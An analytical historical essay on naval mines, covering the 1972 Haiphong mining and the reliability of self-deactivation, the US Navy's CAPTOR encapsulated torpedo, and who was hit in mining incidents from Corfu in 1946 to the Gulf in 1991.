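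President Nixon announced the mining on television on 8 May 1972, and the mines became live three days later. Greer (1997) says in *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor*, a paper written for the US Department of Defense, that shipping stopped at once and that none of the ships in port left. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*, 27 merchant ships from the Soviet bloc and China stayed there for the rest of the year. The delay therefore had almost no disadvantage for the United States, because the announcement had already closed the port. It would be a greater disadvantage against an enemy with good minehunters, because the enemy would have three days to look for mines that could not yet fire.

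The 1969 plan argued that any damage would be "self inflicted", because a captain would have chosen to enter waters that the United States had openly declared unsafe. This argument depended on giving ships a warning and time to leave. Even with both, Greer finds it weak. He compares it to a terrorist with a bomb on an aircraft saying that nobody will get hurt if everyone agrees to his terms. Greer accepts, however, that a state at war may have a just cause, while the terrorist has none.

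### Three ways for a mine to stop

Sterilisation typically uses a timer to break the firing circuit or drain the battery. It leaves the explosive in place, and a diver cannot tell from the outside whether the timer worked. The Americans had to plan for this in North Vietnam's rivers. In a White House memo, Scowcroft (1973, in *Mine Clearing in North Vietnam*) promised disposal experts to help deal with any "dud" destructors left after sweeping.

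Self-destruction destroys the charge and leaves only fragments. The explosion is audible and throws up a column of water, so an observer can count the mines destroyed. But a ship above the mine at that moment is damaged as a target would be, and if the mechanism fails, the whole mine stays in place.

Once its battery is flat, an electrically powered mine can neither sense a ship nor set off its charge, so it shuts down without a timer, even if every other shutdown device has broken. The shutdown date is imprecise, because battery life depends on temperature and on how much work the sensors do. It also has to fall after the planned end of the mine's service, or the navy would lose its minefield early. The explosive remains in the mine, as it did in the German mine that divers lifted from the Thames Estuary in 2019. Many contact mines don't depend on a stored battery, because a chemical horn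 produces its own current when a hull breaks it.

The 1907 duty to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time does not favour any of these methods. Chatham House notes that navies can program modern bottom mines to self-destruct, and that the duty to deal with mines after a war may involve either removing or deactivating them. The law thus mainly addresses the danger to passing ships, though a dredger or a trawl net can still disturb the explosive that a sterilised mine leaves behind.

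### How many stay live

Suppose a navy lays 100 mines, each with a shutdown timer that independently has a 95 per cent chance of working. On average, 5 mines will stay live after their shutdown date. The chance that all 100 timers work is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the navy should assume that the field still contains at least one live mine.

If the mines had a second shutdown mechanism, equally reliable and independent of the timer, both would fail in 0.05 × 0.05 of them, or 0.25 per cent. That would leave an average of 0.25 live mines in a field of 100, and about 22 per cent of such fields would still contain at least one.

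This calculation can be wrong if corrosion stops both mechanisms in the same mine. If that happens in 2 of the 100 mines, and each mechanism's remaining failures are independent, about 2.1 mines stay live on average. That is more than eight times the earlier figure, although each mechanism still works 95 per cent of the time. A third mechanism in the same leaking case would not help with those two mines. They remain dangerous only if the corrosion leaves the firing circuit working. A battery is a good backup to a timer because a fault that cuts the power also prevents the mine from firing.

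GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, gives the Department of Defense's reliability figures for land mines. Most of these mines self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the department says the mechanism works 99.99 per cent of the time. If it fails, the battery should run down within 120 days, which the department claims is more than 99.999 per cent reliable. The department based both figures on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years.

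The tests alone are too few to establish the second figure. Even if every battery in 67,000 tests had run down on time, that would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 22,000 fail. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The department may have other grounds for its figure, since a battery that nobody recharges must run down eventually.

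Field experience also raises doubts about the first figure. US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing land mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so a reliability of 99.99 per cent would have left about 12 that failed to self-destruct. A contractor clearing part of Kuwait reported a very large number of American duds. The Department of Defense said the contractor's report contained inaccuracies, but GAO says the department offered no data to contradict the report's main message. The duds included cluster munitions as well as mines, so their total cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the mines. An unexploded mine may also have had a flat battery, which would mean that self-destruction had failed but self-deactivation had worked.

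These figures do not apply to sea mines, whose timers have to run for months in salt water. The histories of Haiphong by Greer, the U.S. Marine Corps and the Naval History and Heritage Command give no failure rate for the shutdown timers.

### Minefields with an end date

In May, American aircraft laid the first 36 Mark 52 mines, each of 1,000 pounds, in the approaches to Haiphong. Over the next eight months the total rose to 108 of these mines and more than 11,000 destructors along the coast and in the rivers, according to *The Forgotten History*, an account by Gonzales, a retired Navy mine specialist. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Vietnam*, the weapons would either explode or deactivate after a set period, which Greer puts at less than six months. The May minefield would therefore have expired by early November, and the Navy had to lay replacements several times to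 keep the port closed.

Mines that exploded early also had to be replaced. CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018) describes how American pilots south of Haiphong saw more than two dozen mines explode for no apparent reason on 4 August 1972. A solar eruption had reached the Earth that day in only 14.6 hours. The mines were magnetic, and a solar storm can quickly change the Earth's magnetic field over a very wide area.

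The Navy's investigation found "a high degree of probability" that the storm was the cause, according to The Conversation's *Blasts from the past*. The space scientist Delores Knipp and her colleagues reviewed the evidence in *On the little-known consequences of the 4 August 1972 ultra-fast coronal mass ejecta* (2018) and found this explanation broadly consistent with the storm's other effects, such as disturbances to power and communication lines across North America. The standard index of magnetic storms fell to −125 nanotesla, a moderate reading, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the index tracks hourly changes and a magnetic mine can respond to much faster ones. The timing also supports the explanation, because a passage of the paper that appears in the blog post *Now this here is just plain interesting* quotes a report of some two dozen explosions within 30 seconds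 in one minefield, and it is hard to think of another cause that would fire so many separate mines at once.

The total is less certain. Gonzales, citing a 1975 Navy report, says that solar flares in August set off more than 4,000 destructors. The pilots' count of two dozen is consistent with this, since they could see only a small part of the mined waters. But he also says the 4,000 were more than half of all the destructors planted over several years, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that Navy crews had assembled tens of thousands for the 1967–68 campaign. "More than half" makes more sense as a share of the destructors that were live off North Vietnam that August.

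The storm was a shared cause of failure for thousands of mines with similar sensors. A calculation that treated each mine as independent would have put the probability of so many failing together near zero. The storm also delayed the date when the waters would become safe, because each replacement mine started a new active period of up to six months.

### What the sweepers found

The United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement on 27 January 1973, with a protocol that required the Americans to neutralise their mines. The title of the U.S. Navy's *The Mining of North Vietnam, 8 May 1972 to 14 January 1973* (1975) suggests that aircraft were still laying mines two weeks before the signing. A mine laid on 14 January with a life of nearly six months would have stayed live until about mid-July.

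American minesweepers began work on 6 February, and helicopters later towed magnetic and acoustic gear through the channels. They covered 27,000 miles of water and spent about 2,000 hours towing, according to the U.S. Marine Corps. Two helicopters crashed during towing in the spring, and a third came down in the water in July. The sweepers seem to have set off one mine, on 9 March, and Wikipedia's *Operation End Sweep* says it is believed to be the only one that exploded during the operation.

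Greer concludes that most of the mines had shut down on schedule and that the clearance was "actually unnecessary". The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second is too strong for the early months. Some of the mines laid that winter could still have been within their planned lives, and the one that exploded in March was clearly live. That explosion does not show that a timer had failed, since the mine may not have reached its shutdown date. Greer's account of the sweep itself is also not very reliable. He says it ended in early 1974, while both service histories say that the force left on 18 July 1973.

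The crews relied on the timers to some extent. Once the mines in an area had passed their deactivation date, the helicopters switched from full clearance to lighter check sweeps. But a sweep without an explosion did not prove a channel safe, just as it had not off Japan after 1945. So the Navy filled an old landing ship with polyurethane foam to keep it afloat and sent it through the Haiphong channel with a volunteer crew. The U.S. Navy's *Foam "Sink-Proofing" of LST for Test of Haiphong Minesweeping* calls the ship a "guinea pig". It made eight passages, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, and no mine exploded.

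Because of a final disagreement between the two governments, the Americans never swept the ports of Thanh Hoa and Dong Hoi or several small coastal minefields. Ships there had to depend on the timers alone. No reliability figure can be calculated from the single explosion, because these areas were not swept and the number of mines that had already blown up is unknown. The American commander, Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, warned in his report against drawing general conclusions about mine warfare from the operation.

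### Choosing a date before the war ends

A navy has to choose a mine's shutdown date without knowing when the war will end. Suppose it wants to keep a field live for a year by replacing the mines as they expire. If the mines last six months, it has to lay the field only twice, but the newest mines could stay live for almost six months after a ceasefire. Mines that last one month would reduce that danger to a month, but the navy would have to lay the field twelve times.

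The extra layings are a greater burden when the navy cannot return safely. The Haiphong planners of 1969 expected to lose about 3 per cent of their aircraft on a mission, but Greer says the United States lost none while laying the minefield. It could accept the repeat trips that short-lived mines require. A submarine that lays mines secretly off a defended coast takes a serious risk on every trip, so its navy has a strong reason to choose long-lived mines, even though they are more likely to outlast the war.

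A ceasefire does not affect a mine that has no receiver for a shutdown order. A self-deactivation date set too early is easier to correct than one set too late, because the navy can lay more mines if it can still reach the area.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. During a war the minelayer has good reason to hide the date its mines will shut down, since an enemy who knew it could wait. After a ceasefire, publishing the date would help ships to return, but the minelayer may prefer to keep its advantage. According to Greer, the North Vietnamese did not know that most of the mines had shut down. The Americans withdrew their sweepers on 28 February, when North Vietnam delayed the release of prisoners. They withdrew them again on 17 April and did not send them back until June.

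## The CAPTOR encapsulated torpedo in the Cold War

The U.S. Navy built CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo meant to attack only submarines, to mine the deep water that Soviet submarines would cross on their way to attack Atlantic shipping. The minefields off North Vietnam had worked because ships had to use a few shallow channels to reach port, but the submarines had hundreds of miles of water to choose from. CAPTOR was in service from 1979 to 2001, and the Navy seems never to have used it in war.

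### A barrier across the North Atlantic

The main Soviet submarine route to the Atlantic ran from the Barents Sea through the Norwegian Sea and the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Sea Control Mission* (1977), the US Navy already had enough attack submarines to form barriers at such chokepoints, but would need many more if they also had to escort aircraft carriers. One programme for escort duty called for 25 new boats at $8.9 billion, or about $356 million each. The report suggested that minefields could replace submarine barriers in some areas, "notably the North Atlantic", which would free submarines for other work.

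Each CAPTOR cost about $113,000 in 1978, so the price of one submarine would have bought about 3,000 of them. The Naval Submarine League gives a higher price of about $350,000 for 1985, which would reduce the number to about 1,000. This comparison makes the mine look like better value than it was, because a submarine lasts for decades, can move and carries many torpedoes, while a CAPTOR had only one.

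Ordinary mines were also cheap, but a deep barrier needed a huge number of them. In 1975 NSWC, the U.S. Navy's surface weapons centre, estimated how dangerous the American part of the 1918 North Sea Barrage had been. Its 56,611 mines stretched across 134 nautical miles and, if spaced 200 feet apart, would have formed about 14 rows. In water 300 feet deep, each mine had to cover a cross-section of 60,000 square feet. A submarine 25 feet across would touch the mine's 100-foot antenna in only 2,500 square feet of that, so the chance of hitting a mine was 1 in 24 in each row. The chance of getting through all 14 rows was (23/24)¹⁴, or about 0.55, which means the barrage threatened about 45 per cent of crossings.

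NSWC adds that the threat would have been 58 per cent with the mines 300 feet apart, but this looks like a mistake. NSWC raised the number of rows to 21 but apparently kept the 1-in-24 chance for each row, which should have fallen to 1 in 36. With that correction, the threat is still about 45 per cent. Rearranging the same mines makes almost no difference, so a navy that wants a more dangerous barrier needs more mines or mines with a longer reach.

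An encapsulated torpedo has a longer reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each capsule can attack submarines up to one nautical mile away on either side and sinks 45 per cent of those that come that close. These are not CAPTOR's actual figures. A single line of 67 capsules would then span the same 134 miles and pose the same threat as the 56,611 mines. A second line would raise the threat to about 70 per cent. The Greenland-Iceland-UK gap is several times wider, but a line across it would still need only a few hundred capsules. Each capsule that released its torpedo would leave a two-mile hole in its line.

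The mines still had to be laid in time to form a barrier. StrategyPage's *Reminding Russia And China* (2015) says aircraft could spread CAPTOR mines quickly over a very large area. In 1977, the Congressional Budget Office was unsure whether the United States could spare enough aircraft to lay them. Submarines could also lay the mines, and the Naval Submarine League argues that only a minefield laid by submarine can remain secret. However, a submarine that carries mines has less room for torpedoes.

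Laying the barrier during a crisis risked provoking a war, but waiting until war began would let the first Soviet submarines through. A barrier laid late could still catch them when they returned home to rearm. A submarine had only a 30 per cent chance of crossing the 1918 barrage safely in both directions, according to NSWC's figures.

### From the first sound to the torpedo

*Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), a patent that the U.S. Navy filed in 1972, sets out the idea behind CAPTOR and describes a weapon that an aircraft, ship or submarine can lay. The patent is a good guide to the reasoning, but the Navy may have built something different.

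Soon after the weapon enters the water, its anchor separates from the capsule. Pressure-operated devices let out a fine line in steps until the capsule floats upright at a preset depth. A timer delays arming. Until it runs out, the sensors have no power, so the capsule cannot detect or attack anything.

A hydrophone that receives sound from all directions then switches on. Filters remove background noise and surface sounds. If a remaining sound could be a submarine's, the capsule sends a sonar pulse and times the echo, because loudness is a poor guide to distance. The distance is half the pulse's round-trip time multiplied by the speed of sound in sea water, about 1,500 metres per second, so an echo that returns after four seconds has come from 3,000 metres away.

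The last check, which Sondheimer calls a "range and size gate", accepts only a target that is large enough and within the torpedo's reach. Without it, the capsule might fire its only torpedo at a submarine too far away to catch. It makes sense to leave the sonar pulses until this stage because they use power and can warn the submarine. If the target passes, the casing opens and the torpedo starts its own search.

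Descriptions of the weapon the Navy fielded match much of this. Military Periscope, a defence reference service, describes a container that floats upright at a preset depth and holds a "threat analyzer", a library of acoustic signatures and a Mark 46 torpedo. The Federation of American Scientists calls CAPTOR a bottom mine, probably by mistake, since the other accounts that give its position describe it as moored above the seabed.

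It is less certain that the final design used a sonar pulse. The VP-4 Association, a group connected with a U.S. Navy patrol squadron, says the passive sonar detects the submarine and releases the torpedo. The War Zone's *U.S. Is Betting Big On Naval Mine Warfare* also describes a passive system, which used the "reliable acoustic path", a route by which sound from a shallower source reaches a deep hydrophone without bouncing off the surface or the seabed. The Navy may have dropped the pulse, or these short descriptions may leave it out.

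Once released, the torpedo could travel 8,000 yards at 28 knots or more, according to the VP-4 Association. At 28 knots, that distance takes about eight and a half minutes, during which a submarine at 10 knots moves 1.4 nautical miles. The torpedo therefore had to find the target again with its own sonar rather than just head for where the capsule had detected it.

In the patent, the capsule's detection system and signal processor are independent of the torpedo, and the claims include no way to send their results to the torpedo. A torpedo built to those claims would attack any target its own sonar accepted, regardless of how selective the capsule's system was.

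Sondheimer's patent claims include a timer that switches the sensors on but none that switches them off. CAPTOR may still have had a shutdown timer, since a patent's claims cover only what the inventor wants to protect. If it had none, it would have stayed active until its battery ran down, leaving a live torpedo in a capsule that could no longer release it.

### Ships, submarines and friendly submarines

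CAPTOR was much less dangerous to merchant ships than the contact and influence mines of the world wars, because the Navy designed it not to attack anything on the surface. According to the VP-4 Association, the capsule had enough computing power to tell ships from submarines by their sound, and the Navy modified the Mark 46 torpedo to attack only submerged targets. If the capsule misidentified a tanker as a submarine, the torpedo it released should still not attack the tanker.

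The design in the patent distinguishes submarines from surface ships partly by direction. Its active sonar sends and receives in a beam that favours submerged targets, so a ship overhead returns only a weak echo. This works less well at a distance, where a ship and a submarine lie in almost the same direction from the capsule, so the system relies more on its filters there.

Telling a submarine from a surface ship is easier than telling a neutral freighter from an enemy one, which the influence mines of the 1940s could not do. CAPTOR did not need to tell freighters apart because it was designed to ignore surface ships. In the deep North Atlantic of the 1970s, nearly every large man-made object moving under water was a naval submarine. The exceptions were a few research craft, and whales were another possible source of error. It is well documented that CAPTOR was meant to separate ships from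 submarines, and the mechanism is plausible, but the accounts describing it do not include how often it failed.

The evidence that CAPTOR could tell a Soviet submarine from an American one is weaker. The VP-4 Association says the system ignored the acoustic signatures of friendly submarines, and The War Zone says the same in similar words, so the two claims may have a common origin. The signature library that Military Periscope describes would be the obvious way to do this. But Sondheimer's claims never mention nationality, and an American submarine would pass both the filters they describe for "man-made submerged objects" and the gate for range and size.

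A library of submarine sounds is plausible, because submarines differ in their machinery and propellers, and a navy can list the patterns once it has recorded enough of them. But a submarine's sound also changes with speed, depth and repairs, and no library includes a class that has yet to go to sea. The designer therefore has to choose what the capsule does with an unfamiliar submarine. New Soviet boats will get through if it attacks only submarines that match a hostile pattern. If it instead attacks every submarine that does not match a friendly pattern, it may sink a neutral boat, or an American one that sounds different after a refit. The published accounts are compatible with either rule.

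A capsule might also ignore friendly submarines without recognising them as friendly. If American boats were quieter than Soviet ones, a detector set for the louder boats would often miss the American ones. In a trial, the capsule would appear to identify friendly boats, but this protection would fail if a friendly boat sped up and made more noise, and the capsule would also miss a quiet Soviet boat.

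Keeping friendly submarines away from the barrier was probably more dependable than relying on the capsules to recognize them. Suppose the capsules mistake one friendly boat in 20 for a hostile one. If friendly boats come within reach 40 times during a war, the capsules will attack about two of them. If orders to stay away reduce those 40 encounters to two, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.1 with the same sensors. Designers would have to cut the error rate to one in 400 to get the same result without the orders.

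The plan for the barrier fits this explanation. If minefields replaced submarines at the chokepoints, fewer American boats would have needed to be there. But the Congressional Budget Office quotes the Navy's chief, Admiral James Holloway, as saying that the Navy could destroy threats in their base areas, and submarines sent to do so would have had to cross the gap in both directions. The Navy could have left them a safe lane, but a Soviet captain who found it could have used it too.

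*U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (National Academies Press), from a 2001 study by an expert committee, describes a general perception within the Navy that mines were relatively indiscriminate and limited American forces as much as the enemy. This is indirect evidence of how far the Navy trusted CAPTOR, since the remark covers all mines. But officers who believed that CAPTOR reliably spared their own submarines would have had less reason to think this way.

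### Price, numbers and depth

The Naval Ordnance Laboratory developed CAPTOR, and Goodyear Aerospace manufactured it. The laboratory had also designed American influence mines in the Second World War. CAPTOR's price roughly tripled between 1978 and 1985, from $113,000 to $350,000. American consumer prices rose by about two-thirds in those years, so inflation explains only part of the increase. The Naval Submarine League says CAPTOR's high cost and narrow purpose restricted it to a few regions of the world.

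The number of CAPTORs the Navy bought is unclear. National Academies Press refers to a "large inventory", built at the height of the Cold War for use in allied and international waters. But the Naval Submarine League article, written in the late 1980s, complains that other purchases had cut into the plans for CAPTOR and that the Navy was by then producing few or no sea mines. Both accounts can be true if most CAPTORs were built early. Neither gives a total, and "large" might mean several hundred or several thousand.

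Published maximum depths for CAPTOR differ by a factor of almost five. National Academies Press lists it as a medium-depth mine for 150 to 600 feet, while StrategyPage gives a maximum operating depth of 900 metres (nearly 3,000 feet). Another common figure is 1,000 feet.

The range of 150 to 600 feet may refer to the depth of the capsule, which was held on a line well above the seabed, rather than the depth of the water. Much of the Greenland-Iceland-UK gap is deeper than 600 feet, so CAPTOR would have been a poor weapon there if it could not be used in deeper water. The same National Academies Press chapter elsewhere calls it a deep-water mine. The VP-4 Association also says that the Navy considered converting CAPTOR for coastal waters, which would hardly have been necessary if it already worked in 150 feet.

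Sources agree more closely on the torpedo's range, which StrategyPage gives as seven kilometres and the VP-4 Association as 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres). StrategyPage says only that the capsule's sensors were supposed to detect submarines at "several kilometers". The torpedo's range may therefore overstate how much water one CAPTOR could cover. If the sensors could detect a submarine only within three kilometres, the capsule would not have released the torpedo at a more distant target, even one within the torpedo's range.

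### What is known about how well it worked

CAPTOR has no combat record. According to National Academies Press, the United States had not attempted significant mining since 1972, seven years before the weapon entered service. The public descriptions cover what CAPTOR was supposed to do but give no hit rate, failure rate or count of false releases.

An encapsulated torpedo has more ways to fail than a bottom mine, which only has to detect a ship and explode. A CAPTOR had to moor itself at the right depth, arm, detect a submarine, classify it and open its casing. Then the torpedo had to start, find the submarine and hit it. If each of these eight steps worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the weapon would work about 66 per cent of the time. The real figures could be better or worse, but a high success rate for any one part is weak evidence that the complete weapon is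 reliable.

Trials of the complete weapon are expensive, and a small number of firings gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If the Navy had fired 20 CAPTORs and 14 had hit, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would have run from about 46 to 88 per cent. Twenty weapons cost $7 million at 1985 prices, although crews can recover practice torpedoes and use them again. A realistic trial would also have to leave the capsules in the sea for months before firing, because corrosion or a weak battery would not show up in a weapon fired the day after it was laid.

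The danger posed by a CAPTOR barrier would have depended not only on how well each weapon worked, but also on how the capsules' areas overlapped and whether two of them would release torpedoes at the same submarine. According to National Academies Press, there are long-standing disputes over whether the Navy's methods of measuring a minefield's effectiveness were correct.

The Navy might also have struggled to lay the barrier. GAO's *An Assessment of the Navy's Mine Warfare Mission* (1981) found that the Navy would have difficulty with even the most limited mining operation. GAO expected new mines then in development or limited production to help, but only after some time. The report came two years after CAPTOR's introduction, so for at least part of the 1980s the Navy could not count on the barrier.

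### Retirement and the Soviet torpedo mines

The Navy gave up CAPTOR mainly because the threat it was built for had declined. After the Soviet Union collapsed, fewer hostile submarines operated in the open ocean, and the Navy lost interest in medium- and deep-water mines. A 2001 National Academies Press report calls CAPTOR "obsolescent" and says the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock but keeping a small number indefinitely. Seapower's *Navy is pushing advances in offensive mine warfare* says CAPTOR left the inventory in 2001. Both accounts can be correct if the Navy gave up the last few soon after the committee wrote its report.

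The Navy had no successor to CAPTOR ready. It had proposed a littoral sea mine for use against ships and submarines in water 150 to 600 feet deep, but did not fund it. Its published plan also called for mines that a commander could control remotely, without matching funding. The Navy also had few people left who could have built another CAPTOR. The government's own mine development staff had shrunk from about 240 full-time posts in 1987 to 36 in 2000, and the Navy planned to have none in 2002.

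The Soviet Union also developed torpedo mines, including the PMK series. Scharre and Horowitz listed the PMK-2 as still in service in 2015, fourteen years after CAPTOR left service. Their listing does not show whether it could tell one country's submarines from another's. A navy with a PMK-2 barrier would face the same choice about unfamiliar submarines and have the same reason to keep its own submarines away.

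## Who was hit by mines, from Corfu in 1946 to the Gulf in 1991

CAPTOR seems never to have hit anything, but simpler mines damaged dozens of ships between 1946 and 1991, most of them merchant ships from countries outside the dispute. *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law* (2018) counts 24 mining events after the Second World War. The best documented are those that reached a court or drew in a large navy, so they may not be typical.

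### The Corfu Channel, 1946

On 22 October 1946, in peacetime, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the channel between Corfu and Albania. One destroyer, *Saumarez*, struck a mine, and the other, *Volage*, struck a second mine while towing *Saumarez*. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42, according to The Spectator's *Verdict Against Albania* (1949).

The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it twice in early 1945 without finding a mine. Three weeks after the explosions, its minesweepers cut loose 22 moored contact mines of a German type, all recently laid. Naval experts said the layout would stop any vessel drawing ten feet of water or more. Whether a ship was at risk therefore depended only on its draft, and many merchant ships would have sat deep enough to be hit. A total of 2,884 ships had called at Corfu on their way through the channel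 between April 1936 and December 1937.

Britain alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen crews load mines onto two minesweepers, which left port about four days before the explosions. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), found this evidence insufficient for so serious a charge and concluded that the minelayers "remain unknown".

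The court still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines. The nearest one lay 500 metres from a coast that Albanian lookouts were watching closely, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. On a moonless night in January 1949, the court's experts tested the lookouts' view with a small, blacked-out motor ship and could see it from the shore up to 1,900 metres away. On the day of the explosions, a lookout post had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first one struck a mine, but nobody warned them.

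The court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity", the freedom of shipping and a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. It did not rely on the 1907 Hague convention, which applies only in war. The judges also found unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel without permission, according to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Yet that sweep had produced much of the evidence against Albania. Two and a half years after the explosions, the court found that Albania had known about the mines but could not establish who had laid them.

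### Nicaragua's harbours, 1984

On 25 February 1984, two Nicaraguan fishing boats struck mines in the port of El Bluff. Over the next five weeks, mines in other Nicaraguan ports damaged a Dutch dredger, a Panamanian ship and a Soviet tanker, among others. Nicaragua claimed that mines had damaged or destroyed 12 vessels, killed two people and wounded 14.

The contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government with American support, claimed responsibility. One of their former leaders later swore that a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official had told him to make the claim and that his group had played no part. On 10 April, US senators heard that the CIA's director had told the Senate intelligence committee that President Reagan had approved the agency's plan to mine the ports. The Senate voted the same day against funding the mining.

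Attribution had taken about six weeks and had come from the US Congress. Nicaragua never captured an unexploded mine. In its 1986 judgment, the International Court of Justice found that President Reagan had authorised the mining, that people paid by the CIA had carried it out, and that the US government had never officially warned shipping.

Press reports described the mines as small and noisy, and Reagan said they "couldn't sink a ship", which suggests they were meant to frighten ships away. Insurance rates rose, some companies stopped sending ships, and the mines closed or restricted the ports for about two months. The damage to foreign merchant ships was therefore a predictable result of the plan. Letts (2014), in *Beyond Hague VIII*, lists notification of minefields among the principles that the court's judgments have reinforced, but a government can hardly issue an official warning if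 it wants to hide its part in the mining.

### The Red Sea, 1984

Between 9 July and 15 August 1984, explosions damaged 17 merchant ships near the two ends of the Red Sea. *Revisiting the 1984 Naval Mining of the Red Sea* (Mobley, 2022) lists the ships under 14 flags, including those of the Soviet Union, China, Japan and both German states. None sank. Between 1,800 and 2,000 ships used the Red Sea each month, so the mines damaged fewer than one in a hundred, but six countries sent 26 ships to search for the mines.

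Suspicion fell on the *Ghat*, a Libyan cargo ship that entered the Red Sea from the Suez Canal on 6 July. Its voyage took about a week longer than usual. CIA analysts concluded from the crew list that the Libyan Navy's chief frogman was aboard. Inspectors in Marseille found damage to the stern ramp that suggested the crew had lowered it at sea, where they could have rolled mines off it.

Egypt's defence minister said he had been "100 percent sure" of Libya's guilt since 17 August. On 28 August the CIA thought Libya the most likely culprit but called the evidence inconclusive. In October a British minister told Parliament that the government did not know who had laid the mine its navy had recovered, according to Hansard (1984). Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, denied responsibility. O'Flaherty, in *The Red Sea 1984*, stresses that nobody has ever formally attributed the mining. The circumstantial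 case against Libya is still strong, and the other suspects had good reasons to keep the canal open. Iran used it heavily, and the mines had damaged two Soviet ships.

On 12 September the British minehunter *Gavinton* found the only newly laid mine that anyone recovered. It was a Soviet-designed influence mine, apparently made in 1981, with more than 700 kilograms of explosive. Its arming delay was 8 days and 19 hours, but an electrical fault had stopped the clock from starting, so the mine never armed. Counting that delay back from 27 July, when most of the explosions began, gives a laying date of about 18 July, a few days before the *Ghat* returned north through the canal.

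O'Flaherty suggests that the opposite fault, in a mine from the same operation, caused the first explosion, on 9 July. In his account, that mine's arming delay failed and the mine became live at once.

Most of the damage was slight for such a large charge. The Royal Navy's clearance commander thought the sensors were so sensitive that the mines fired too early and too far from the ships. One exploded 80 metres from a Chinese container ship. Mobley suggests that Qadhafi may have wanted to create the impression of a large mining campaign. If so, a sensitive setting would have suited him, because it let each mine threaten a wider area, though it also reduced the damage.

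### The Gulf, 1987 to 1991

During the Iran–Iraq War, both sides attacked merchant ships. By 1987 the attacks had damaged more than 200, according to *On this day 24 July 1987* (2026). Mines probably caused only a small share of this damage. *Naval mines* cites a July 1987 newspaper headline saying that five tankers had hit mines in the Gulf.

The fifth was the *Bridgeton*, one of 11 Kuwaiti tankers that the United States had put under its own flag and promised to escort. It struck an Iranian mine on 24 July 1987, during the first convoy. Nobody was hurt and the ship stayed afloat. According to *Operation Earnest Will*, the three American warships then followed in its wake because the 413,000-ton tanker could survive another mine better than they could.

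The United States did not retaliate. *Deterrence Without Escalation* (Mobley, 2022) cites a British embassy report that the lack of casualties and of a "clear-cut attack by Iran" had kept tempers down. In October an Iranian missile damaged another of the reflagged tankers, leaving less doubt about who had attacked, and American destroyers shelled an Iranian oil platform within days.

On 10 August the tanker *Texaco Caribbean*, chartered by American interests and carrying Iranian oil, struck a mine near Fujairah, just outside the Gulf. The mine was probably Iranian, in which case Iran had damaged a ship carrying its own exports.

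Attribution became easier in September, when American forces caught the Iranian ship *Iran Ajr* laying mines and seized it with some still aboard. On 14 April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine and nearly sank. Navy divers recovered other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those on mines from the *Iran Ajr*, according to *Operation Praying Mantis*. Four days after the explosion, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms and warships and left the frigate *Sahand* burning.

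The United States accepted the serial numbers as proof. In 2003, the International Court ruled on Iran's complaint about the attacks on its platforms and called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive. The reprisals did not stop Iran's attacks on shipping. Mobley attributes the end of the campaign to Iraqi victories and falling support in Iran for the war.

Iraq mined the northern Gulf after it occupied Kuwait. On 18 February 1991 the USS *Tripoli*, which was carrying mine-clearing helicopters, struck a moored contact mine. A few hours later an influence mine damaged the cruiser USS *Princeton*. Both ships stayed afloat. Iraq was immediately identified as the source of the mines because it was openly at war with the United States and its allies. By then warships probably made up most of the traffic off Kuwait, so even a contact mine was likely to hit one.

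### Three causes of harm

| Mining | Who laid the mines | Likely target | Ships hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel, 1946 | Unknown | Any vessel drawing ten feet or more | Two British destroyers |
| Nicaragua, 1984 | People working for the CIA | Shipping using the ports | 12 vessels, by Nicaragua's count |
| Red Sea, 1984 | Probably Libya | Traffic to and from the Suez Canal | 17 merchant ships under 14 flags |
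| *Bridgeton*, 1987 | Iran | The American convoy | A reflagged Kuwaiti tanker |
| *Samuel B. Roberts*, 1988 | Probably Iran | The American escort operation | An American frigate |
| Northern Gulf, 1991 | Iraq | American and allied warships | Two American warships |

A mine may hit the wrong ship because its sensor cannot tell ships apart, because the minelayer does not care who is hit, or because the mine drifts away or stays active after its purpose has ended. One way to separate these causes is to ask what would have changed if each mine had carried a sensor that could always recognise a ship's type, owner and cargo.

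The *Texaco Caribbean* is the ship most likely to have been hit because a mine could not distinguish it from an intended target. If Iran laid the mine, it had good reason to spare a tanker full of Iranian oil, and a perfect sensor would have made that possible. The same may be true of the two Soviet ships in the Red Sea, since Libya, if it laid those mines, had little to gain by angering the country that sold it weapons.

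A better sensor would not have protected the ships off Nicaragua, because the minelayers wanted to keep merchant ships away from the ports and would have set the sensor to fire on them. Indifference to who was hit also explains most of the damage in the Red Sea. Whoever laid those mines put them beside one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and the recovered mine's ship counter was at zero, so the first vessel to match its settings would have set it off. Better sensors can increase the harm such a minelayer does by saving the mines for larger ships, as American planners tried to do off Japan in 1945.

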